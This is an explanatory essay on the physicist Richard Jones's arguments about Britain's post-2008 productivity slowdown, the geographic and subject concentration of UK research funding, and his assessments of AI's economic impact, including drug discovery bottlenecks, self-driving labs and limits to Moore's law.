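Jones argues that growth in British productivity, or economic output per hour worked, slowed sharply around 2008, and that weak R&D is part of the reason. He also argues that the government concentrates its research money in a few places and fields, and that spreading it would raise growth elsewhere. The slowdown is well established, but his other claims are harder to prove.

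In *The UK's continuing economic growth crisis* (Soft Machines, 2025), he measures the slowdown by GDP per person, partly because the official productivity data have technical problems. GDP per person grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1955 and 2008 and returned to the same path after every recession, but it did not return to that path after the financial crisis. It grew by only 1.4 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019. By late 2025 it was £16,500, or 29 per cent, below the old path, which implies about £40,000 a person instead of £57,000.

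Other sources find a similar break. Mainly Macro's *We are in an unprecedented era of UK relative macroeconomic decline* (2022), by the economist Simon Wren-Lewis, gives an earlier trend of 2.25 per cent. The Irish Times' *The roots of the British malaise lie in a sick economy* (2025) uses International Monetary Fund figures to put the shortfall at 33 per cent of the 1990–2007 trend, the largest among the G7 countries and Spain.

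These percentages assume that the old growth rate could have continued, which is doubtful because growth slowed in other rich countries too. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) makes a more useful comparison with the United States. Output was £37,000 a person in the year it examined. It would have been £47,000 on the old trend, but £41,000 if Britain had matched American growth since 2008. So only £4,000 of the £10,000 shortfall comes from growing more slowly than the United States, and British research policy can't explain much of the rest.

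Jones argues that Brexit may have made the slowdown worse but can't have started it, because the slowdown began in 2008 and the referendum was in 2016. He therefore looks for causes in the 1990s, when the government withdrew from applied research, privatised industries cut their R&D, and struggling conglomerates such as ICI and GEC turned away from R&D too. He also blames low investment overall, a currency that North Sea oil had made too strong, and a banking bubble. Austerity, Brexit, Covid and the energy shock then did further damage.

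Economists often break productivity growth into two parts:

growth in output per hour ≈ α × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, about a third. Total factor productivity is the growth that remains after accounting for workers' machines and buildings. Chadha and Samiri find that it accounts for most of Britain's slowdown, though weak investment matters too. The Resolution Foundation's *As good as it gets?* attributes about 80 per cent of the slump to it. This fits Jones's account, because new products and methods should raise total factor productivity. But better management or a shift of workers into better firms should raise it too, and the calculation can't separate their effects from those of R&D.

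A rough estimate suggests that R&D can explain only a small part of the slowdown. If we ignore the loss in value of old knowledge, R&D adds about ρ × (R/Y) to annual growth, where R/Y is its share of GDP and ρ is the yearly return to society on each pound. Suppose the cuts of the 1990s left R&D lower by 0.5% of GDP, and that each pound would have returned 25 pence a year. Growth would then be 0.125 percentage points a year lower, whereas growth in GDP per person slowed by 0.9 points. For the cuts to explain the whole slowdown, each pound would have had to return £1.80 a year.

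The timing is also awkward for Jones's explanation. R&D declined gradually, GDP per person stayed on trend for about another decade, and then growth slowed suddenly during a banking crisis. Jones compares the delay to a householder who neglects the roof and feels richer until it leaks. Long lags are plausible, but they make the explanation hard to test. Mainly Macro (2026) cautions that it is "tempting" to start the poor period in 2007 and therefore to blame the financial crisis; an earlier start would help Jones's case. Other economists emphasise the fading benefits of the computing boom, or weak demand after 2010, which gave firms little reason to invest. Jones accepts that weak demand made things worse. He usually claims only that the decline in R&D contributed to the slowdown, and his evidence supports that.

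### *The Biomedical Bubble*

In *The Biomedical Bubble* (2018), Jones and James Wilsdon, professor of research policy at Sheffield, asked whether Britain was spending its research money on the right subjects. The innovation foundation Nesta published the report, which drew on existing statistics on government budgets and a survey of health research grants by the main public and charitable funders.

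Defence's share of government R&D spending fell from 37 per cent in 1995 to 16 per cent in 2015. Health was one of the main gainers and reached about 23 per cent, while energy had 2.5 per cent. The Medical Research Council's share of research council spending rose from 16 per cent in 2004 to 24 per cent in 2015, and its spending grew by 75 per cent in real terms. Within health research, 52 per cent of the money went to basic biomedical science and about 5 per cent to preventing illness. London, Oxford and Cambridge received more than half of the total, although life expectancy varies across the country by up to eight years.

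Jones and Wilsdon used "bubble" to mean a circle of scientists, funders and politicians who reinforced one another's commitment to biomedical science beyond what the evidence justified. They did not think the science itself was worthless. The policy also relied on a drug industry whose output of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D had been halving every nine years.

They made nine recommendations. Two were that the government should separate its strategy for the drug industry from its strategy for health, and set up a National Institute for People Powered Health, preferably outside the south-east, to study prevention and care. The other seven were for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which had just brought the research councils together. They wanted it to debate its priorities openly, give the regions a voice, favour them when locating large new facilities, and experiment with ways of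 awarding grants, including lotteries.

The report attracted a lot of attention. *The Lancet* ran an editorial headed "time to burst the biomedical bubble", and Soft Machines' *More on the biomedical bubble* quotes a *Financial Times* column describing drug funding as "out of all proportion to the results". Fiona Watt, executive chair of the Medical Research Council, replied on the council's website in August 2018 in a piece titled "Popping the bubble".

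The council had already published a substantial case for the value of medical research, in a series of studies with the Wellcome Trust and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The estimated return was 24 to 28 pence a year for every pound spent, counting both economic growth and better health. Jones and Wilsdon give two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. Some of the health gains came from people giving up smoking and from other public health measures. The estimates also describe research from decades ago, when drug companies got more from their R&D.

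Both are good reasons not to expect the next pound to earn 24 per cent. But they don't show that prevention research would earn more. That would require an estimate of what an extra pound achieves in each field. Pharmaceuticals are also one of the few industries in which British companies are strong. Jones himself later reported on Soft Machines that British-owned firms do 7.5 per cent of the world's pharmaceutical R&D but only 2.8 per cent of all business R&D. Within two years of the report, Covid had also given every government a reason to want a large biomedical base. Jones and Wilsdon admit that being a physicist and a social scientist in the north may have influenced them. Jones had also just spent five years on the council of EPSRC, which funds other sciences.

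### *The Missing Four Billion*

Nesta's *The Missing £4 Billion* (2020), which Jones wrote with the data scientist Tom Forth, grew out of the Barnsley post. They separated each region's business R&D from the R&D done by universities, government and charities, then compared the amounts per resident with those in France and Germany. The areas containing London, Oxford and Cambridge had 21 per cent of Britain's population, 31 per cent of its business R&D and 46 per cent of its public and charitable R&D. Per resident, these areas had about 3.2 times as much public and charitable R&D as the rest of the country, but only 1.7 times as much business R&D.

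The title comes from what Jones and Forth call a "crude calculation". They estimated that raising public R&D per head everywhere to the level of London, the South East and the East of England would cost a little over £4 billion a year, including £1.6 billion for the north of England and £1.4 billion for the Midlands. Nationally, businesses spend about £2 on R&D for every £1 of public money, so Nesta put the missing private investment at a further £8 billion.

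Jones and Forth made 12 recommendations, including giving nations, regions and cities control of a quarter of any increase in public R&D spending. English cities would receive the money through "Innovation Deals" once they had shown they could spend it well. Jones and Forth also wanted to create new research centres suited to local industries and to end the extra weight that one university funding formula gave to London. They thought earlier efforts had been far too small to work. In the 2000s, England's regional development agencies controlled only 1.6 per cent of the national R&D budget.

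Supporters of the existing system think money should go to the best research, wherever it is. Strong departments attract good scientists and can share expensive equipment, and a discovery made in Cambridge may help a firm anywhere. Calver and Press (2020), in *The regional way forward for R&D*, welcomed the paper but conceded that people in research had always "struggled to square quality with geography". Jones and Forth reply that research excellence partly reflects past spending. London, the East and the South East received 71 per cent of a series of large capital investments between 2007 and 2014, and new buildings need running costs for years. If the budget kept growing, sharing out only new money would also avoid cuts to the existing centres.

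Their evidence that location matters supports both sides. American patents suggest that the benefits of new knowledge fall off quickly beyond 25 miles, and drug companies' R&D is most strongly linked to public research within 10 kilometres. Cambridge's laboratories may therefore do little for Barnsley. But if being close together is so valuable, breaking up a successful cluster would lose some of that benefit.

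The £8 billion is the weakest number in the paper. London has a lot of public research and relatively little business R&D, so the two-to-one ratio doesn't hold everywhere. In Germany, which Jones and Forth admire, the government has long supported research in the former East, yet business R&D there remains well below the national average. The region's economy has overtaken the north of England's, but it also received large general transfers from richer states.

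The size of the gap also depends on the choice of measure. *Regional policy and R&D* (Chaytor, Gottlieb and Reid, 2021) has a chapter on this "dilemma of the denominators". The south-east produces more per person than most of the country, so dividing research money by economic output would make the imbalance look smaller. Estimates of the national shortfall have also changed. Jones and Forth put British R&D at 1.66 per cent of GDP, against an average of 2.37 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics found that it had missed a lot of R&D in small firms, and it revised Britain's figure to above 2.4 per cent. This weakens the claim that Britain does too little research overall, but not the claim that public money is unevenly spread.

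### Putting it into practice in Manchester

In December 2019, Research Professional News' *Playbook speaks with 'the brains behind the brains' of government R&D policy* reported that Jones's work had caught the attention of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. A UK ministerial speech, *Levelling up research and innovation right across the United Kingdom*, credits Jones and Forth with showing that it was public investment that lagged in some regions.

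Jones joined the University of Manchester a few days after the first Covid lockdown began. He and local leaders developed the idea for Innovation Greater Manchester, which aimed to create 100,000 jobs, in video calls about the city's recovery. In 2021 he told Times Higher Education that Manchester "ought to be like Düsseldorf, but it's not". He argued that training people wouldn't be enough, because poorer towns also need firms that want skilled workers. He hoped to build a larger version of Sheffield's manufacturing park between Rochdale and Bury.

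The University of Manchester later made him Vice-President for Regional Innovation and Civic Engagement. Its *New University role to build innovation and policy links in Greater Manchester* describes the job as connecting the university with local businesses and policymakers. He held the post until he retired.

The government's Levelling Up White Paper of February 2022 promised to increase public R&D spending outside the greater South East by at least 40 per cent by 2030. It also announced the Innovation Accelerator, which divided £100 million among Greater Manchester, the West Midlands and the Glasgow region over about three years. Local leaders and national funders chose the projects together, as Jones had wanted.

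In his farewell speech, posted on Soft Machines, Jones judges that he and his colleagues were "pretty successful" in changing national policy and bringing money to Manchester, and notes that the Accelerator survived the 2024 change of government. He admits that its first attempt to involve further education colleges, which teach mainly vocational courses, did not fully work, but calls a later programme for all nine of the area's colleges "a huge success". The Rochdale–Bury site is now part of a development zone called Atom Valley, where a materials and manufacturing centre should open in late 2027.

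The White Paper and the ministerial speech are good independent evidence that his ideas influenced policy. Showing that they made Greater Manchester richer would require figures on jobs, private investment or productivity, and his speech has none. The Accelerator also spent only about £33 million a year across three regions, less than 1 per cent of the missing £4 billion. By the standard Jones and Forth applied to the regional development agencies, that is too little to be expected to change a regional economy.

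Its successor, the Local Innovation Partnerships Fund, is worth up to £500 million. Over four years that would be at most £125 million a year, about 3 per cent of the gap. CaSE, a group that campaigns for science, reports in its *Update on the new UKRI strategy and delivery plan* that UKRI was still rolling the fund out in 2026.

### The end of a consensus

Soon after he retired, Jones took part in a Royal Society panel on the state's role in R&D and published his remarks on Soft Machines as *UK Science in a post-liberal world*. He argues that since about 2004, governments of every party have agreed to fund basic science, train skilled people and help universities to commercialise their research. Budgets rose, and universities came to dominate the system. He thought it "quite likely" that this agreement would end within a few years. Combined support for Labour and the Conservatives had fallen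 to about 35 per cent, while Reform and the Greens, whose supporters trust science less, were gaining. He expected pressure to "re-build, re-energise, re-arm and re-industrialise". He said that he meant to be provocative.

The following month, UKRI announced that it would divide £38.6 billion over four years between curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies (Rathbone, 2026, *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?*). In Soft Machines' *UK science policy in transition*, Jones calls this the biggest upheaval in government research funding since the 1980s. The research councils would have little more than £800 million of the roughly £9.6 billion a year for projects that scientists propose within their own disciplines.

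He is more worried about how universities pay for research, on which they lose £5 billion a year. Endowments, donations and other income cover about £2 billion of that. Overseas students' fees used to cover the rest, but the £3.2 billion surplus from teaching them must now also cover a £1.7 billion loss on teaching British students.

The Conservatives, who had created UKRI, challenged the consensus more directly. Soft Machines' *Winds of change for UK science policy* discusses their plan to cut UKRI's budget by 20 per cent, or £6 billion over three years, and spend the money on military drones. Jones had expected the danger to come from Reform and the Greens, and he interprets the plan as a response to Reform. He wants scientists to show that research can improve living standards, public services, energy supplies and security, and to accept changes in how they work if it doesn't.

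Jones thinks some change to UKRI was inevitable, but the new system is quite different from what he and Forth proposed in 2020. They wanted cities and regions to control a quarter of any new money, whereas the largest programmes now follow a list of industries that ministers in London have chosen.

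## What has he said about artificial intelligence?

Jones's writing on artificial intelligence grew out of his interest in productivity. His first long post on the subject, *Productivity and artificial intelligence* on Soft Machines, is based on a talk he gave for the Productivity Institute. The post dates from late 2023, since he described it in May 2025 as eighteen months old. It begins with the puzzle that machine learning had improved enormously over a decade without any effect he could detect on productivity growth. The economist Robert Solow had made the same complaint about computers in 1987.

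The economist Robert Gordon's gloomy explanation is that recent inventions matter less than electricity, antibiotics or mass car ownership did. A more hopeful one is that the gains take time. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through belts and pulleys. Their owners had to rearrange the whole building before electric motors were much use, and output could dip while they did it. Jones doesn't choose between these explanations, but looks at the drug industry, where AI had raised high hopes.

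### AlphaFold and the rate-limiting step

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins fold into one particular shape that determines what they do. Theorists had tried for decades to work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Jones says AlphaFold succeeded because the problem was well posed and because the program could learn from a large, carefully kept public collection of protein structures, which academic laboratories had measured over many years.

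AI has also been useful for proposing new drug molecules, for instance ones that fit a target protein. But Jones cites the pharmaceutical analyst Jack Scannell, who argues that drug development is slowed less by the search for candidates than by screening tests and disease models (cells or animals that stand in for patients) that are bad at predicting which candidates will work. Jones's cautionary example is BenevolentAI, a British company worth €1.5 billion when it joined the Amsterdam stock market in 2021. One of its drugs failed in mid-stage trials, it laid off 180 staff, and its value fell to €90 million. One failure is weak evidence, because most candidates fail however they are found, but it is what we would expect if Scannell is right.

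The arithmetic behind the argument is simple. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time, and AI makes that step s times as fast, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose the step takes 20 per cent of the time. Even if AI removes it, the other 80 per cent remains, so the whole process becomes at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. This calculation applies when steps happen one after another. On a production line where every station works at once, speeding up any station except the slowest does not increase output.

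Scannell is concerned more with failures than with time. Suppose a company spends £20 million finding each candidate and £80 million testing it, and one candidate in ten becomes a drug. Each drug costs £1 billion. If AI found the candidates for free, the cost would fall to £800 million. If a better disease model instead doubled the success rate, the cost would fall to £500 million. AI might also help build that model, so the argument is about where companies should apply AI and doesn't set a fixed limit on what it can do for medicine.

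Jones expected less of large language models. He thought they had solved machine translation and sped up programming, and would raise output wherever work is limited by how quickly people can read or write prose, as in marketing or routine legal work. But he described what they write as "plausible, though derivative and not wholly reliable, prose". That description is out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and the proof passed the Lean proof checker.

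A derivative text can't answer a question that nobody had answered before. The result fits half of Jones's explanation of AlphaFold, because a mathematical conjecture is about as well posed as a problem can be. But there was no archive of solved cases to learn from. Automatic proof checking seems to make up for some of the data that Jones thought AI needed.

### Making polymers and testing them

Some time between that post and May 2025, Jones went to a conference on polymers and data and wrote *How much can artificial intelligence and machine learning accelerate polymer science?* for Soft Machines. His own field is a hard case for AI. Software can extract measurements from published papers, and a group at Cambridge has used this method to build datasets with thousands of entries for other materials. This is harder for polymers because a name such as polyethylene covers many subtly different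 substances, depending on how chemists made them, and a single number often can't describe a property. The glass transition of polystyrene, for example, can change with the film's thickness, its support and the method of measurement.

Jones suspects that machine learning will need large new datasets made for each problem. The number of possible experiments is a serious obstacle. Six ingredients or conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, which would take a laboratory 27 years to test at a hundred a day. An automated laboratory can instead choose each experiment based on earlier results. It has to divide its effort between improving a good recipe and looking for a better one elsewhere.

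Lee Cronin at Glasgow has automated the glassware used in chemistry, while Andy Cooper at Liverpool has automated the researcher's work with ordinary industrial robots. Cooper's reasoning is that the large market for such robots keeps pushing their price down. Jones thought a "self-driving lab" was a realistic aim, though one that could handle many kinds of chemistry was still a long way off. He thought existing theory would help too, by speeding up training and making predictions more reliable outside the range of the data. His main conclusion was that processing text would never be enough, and that someone or something must still make the material and test it.

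### Three scenarios

In a May 2025 Soft Machines post, *The economic impact of AI*, Jones sets out three possible futures. He doesn't say how likely each one is and calls himself "deeply uncertain". He is more interested in what different people assume and how that affects what they do.

In "Intelligence explosion", AI improves AI in a runaway process, and self-driving laboratories extend the acceleration to the physical world. The biggest effect is on computing itself, as three-dimensional assemblies of nanoscale components replace today's chips. Whoever gets there first gains unprecedented economic and political power. Jones calls this a fairly conservative version of the Silicon Valley consensus. People who accept this view will put everything into AI and see little reason to continue ordinary science. He thought it fair to assume that developers were already using AI to improve their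 algorithms.

In "Excel in prose", language models do for verbal reasoning what spreadsheets did for bookkeeping. Productivity growth recovers, perhaps doubling to the rate of the 1990s, but only after firms change how they work. Medicine benefits less than people hoped, because scientists don't understand enough biology. Jones attributes this view to most economists and policymakers outside the AI business. It is also the closest to what he argued in 2023, though he doesn't say he favours it.

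In the "Crash and burn" scenario, AI is a financial bubble. Models keep producing false information, free competing models drive down prices, and investors never recover what they spent on data centres. Banks fail and people lose their savings, although scientists eventually find good uses for the abandoned computers. Jones points out that the market value of the seven largest American technology companies rose by about $7 trillion between January 2023 and May 2025. He called the scenario contrarian at the time, but in his end-of-year review on Soft Machines he said it had become mainstream. The crash had not happened by December 2026.

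The other published scenarios to compare are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek, Charles Jones (a Stanford economist) and colleagues. It models modest, substantial and extreme automation of cognitive work up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme case, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the economy is about a third larger but workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers together then earn about what they would have earned without AI, since 45 per cent of 1.33 is 0.6, and the owners of capital get the whole gain. Richard Jones puts no numbers on his winner-takes-all economy, so the extreme case is a useful indication of how large the effect could be.

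### Has AI raised productivity yet?

By May 2025 Jones thought the productivity puzzle might be starting to resolve. American productivity had picked up since 2023, partly because of oil, gas and technology companies, but also because of services that merely use technology. Batten (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, reports that AI use in American industries seems to go with higher productivity but explains only a small fraction of the national improvement. She also finds some sign that AI has contributed in Britain.

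US nonfarm business productivity was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. So AI that can settle famous conjectures has not yet caused an obvious jump in output per hour, which is what we would expect from Richard Jones's argument about slow adjustment. But the figures would look much the same in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, so they can't rule one out. Charles Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

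### Where does he stand on AI risk?

In his posts on AI from 2023 to 2025, Jones doesn't say whether AI could cause a catastrophe or address alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In 2023 he declined to discuss artificial general intelligence, which he placed where "technology, biology and eschatology" meet. At the end of 2025 he wrote on Soft Machines that he didn't think anyone knew how the story would play out, "least of all me". He does describe the political danger of a few people controlling an overwhelmingly powerful technology, and the financial danger of a crash that damages the real economy.

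His view of the singularity doesn't settle whether he thinks AI is dangerous, since someone can doubt that superhuman AI is near and still fear it, or expect it and think it harmless. His 2016 interview with Danaylov touched on why physicists are so prominent on both sides of the wider debate. In 2026 he has been writing about research funding, and Soft Machines' *UK science must deliver on its promise of economic growth* (2026) condenses three long posts on that subject.

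### Moore's law and the supply of computing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. People also use the name for the growth of computing power, or for the idea that technology in general is accelerating, which underlies predictions of a singularity. In *Moore's Law, past and future* (Soft Machines, 2025), Jones argues that Moore's law in the strict sense is over.

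To find the smallest area a transistor can occupy, Jones multiplies two real distances on the chip, the spacing of the wires and the spacing of the transistors' gates. He ignores labels such as "5 nm", which he calls a marketing device. From 1994 to 2002 that area halved about every 2.2 years. A design in which the transistor stands up like a fin prolonged the trend after 2012, but the "2 nm" chips of 2025 show a marked levelling off. In its 2023 roadmap, the industry expects one more doubling of density around 2031, from putting one transistor on top of another, and after that relies on stacking whole circuits in layers.

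Shrinking transistors also made them faster, until heat became a limit in the mid-2000s. In the two decades before that, computing power grew more than a thousandfold. Recent gains have come more from software, specialised designs and better ways of packaging several chips together. Only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, came from miniaturisation. AI companies also buy more chips, but Jones calls this growth linear, whereas their demand for computing grows exponentially.

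The growth from buying more chips is "linear" in cost, but not necessarily in time. Twice as many chips cost roughly twice as much, but a company that raises its spending by the same percentage every year still gets exponential growth. According to figures Jones gives on Soft Machines, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta increased their capital spending on AI by 63 per cent, from $151 billion in 2023 to $246 billion in 2024. Ten more years at that rate would bring it to about $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of the present American economy. Buying more chips therefore can't keep pace with exponential demand for long, but that doesn't mean AI is about to stall.

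AI progress has also depended less on extra computing than Jones's emphasis on hardware suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing it used. Jones did count software among the sources of progress, but he wondered whether its returns would diminish. So far they haven't diminished enough to stop rapid progress. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow the search for better algorithms.

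Jones doesn't think computing itself has reached a limit. Today's chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum, which for erasing one bit is kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. He suspects that the chip industry's success with its present technology has crowded out better ones.

### Altman's robot factories

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined a million humanoid robots running an entire supply chain, from mines to factories, and building more robots and chip plants. Jones replied in *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, on Soft Machines, that factories don't automate by replacing each worker with a humanoid robot. Chemical works don't use humanoids to stir their tanks, and the robots that carry silicon wafers around chip plants run on wheels. In his end-of-year review he asked whether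 Altman's vision was the result of ignorance about industry, an overheated metaphor or "just bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth.

The shape of the robots matters little, because wheeled machines could build more machines too. Jones's better objection is that much of the knowledge needed to build an advanced factory isn't on the internet. Engineers carry it in their heads, or companies keep it secret. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most powerful AI chips, has some of the most automated plants in the world, yet it employs 84,000 people, more than 80 per cent of them graduates. It spends $6 billion a year on R&D and has a formal system for recording its trade secrets.

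Jones expects AI to matter in such plants by tuning each machine and running a virtual model of the whole production line. He thinks China is pursuing this approach aggressively, while something like Altman's vision may be driving strategy in the United States. He also recommends that manufacturers train AI on the data their machines produce. His objection to Altman becomes weaker as this training captures more of their engineers' knowledge.

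### What if AI does the research itself?

In the earlier example, AI took over a single step and the limit was 1.25. If it takes over steps that make up 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 10, and at 99 per cent it rises to 100. The formula still holds, but it no longer justifies modest expectations if the remaining part can get small enough.

That part may be smallest in AI research, nearly all of which happens on computers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a "virtuous circle" in which AI agents and better algorithms improve each other. Suppose a project needs nine months of thinking and programming and three months of running experiments. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project four times as fast, and the supply of chips would then limit its speed. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even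 full automation of AI research wouldn't be enough for superintelligence. Richard Jones's explosion scenario also requires laboratories that run themselves. The British research agency ARIA is exploring such systems, which would form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results, according to its *AI in Science*.

The economist Ben Jones goes further in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, arguing that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only humans can deal with. Richard Jones's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a trial that follows patients for two years takes two years whether people or machines run it.

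AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a test in which an agent must work out how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent gets one heating experiment and a simulator, and can design four more experiments. In some cases the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint, and the agent isn't told. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those cases reliably at their default settings. In 2023 Jones thought AI suited well-posed problems with huge datasets, whereas this test gives the agent little data and sometimes an incomplete simulator.

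Better choices help most when each experiment is quick. In drug development, the largest saving would come from an AI that could predict which candidates will fail in patients, but the data to train and check it would have to come largely from trials, which accumulate slowly.
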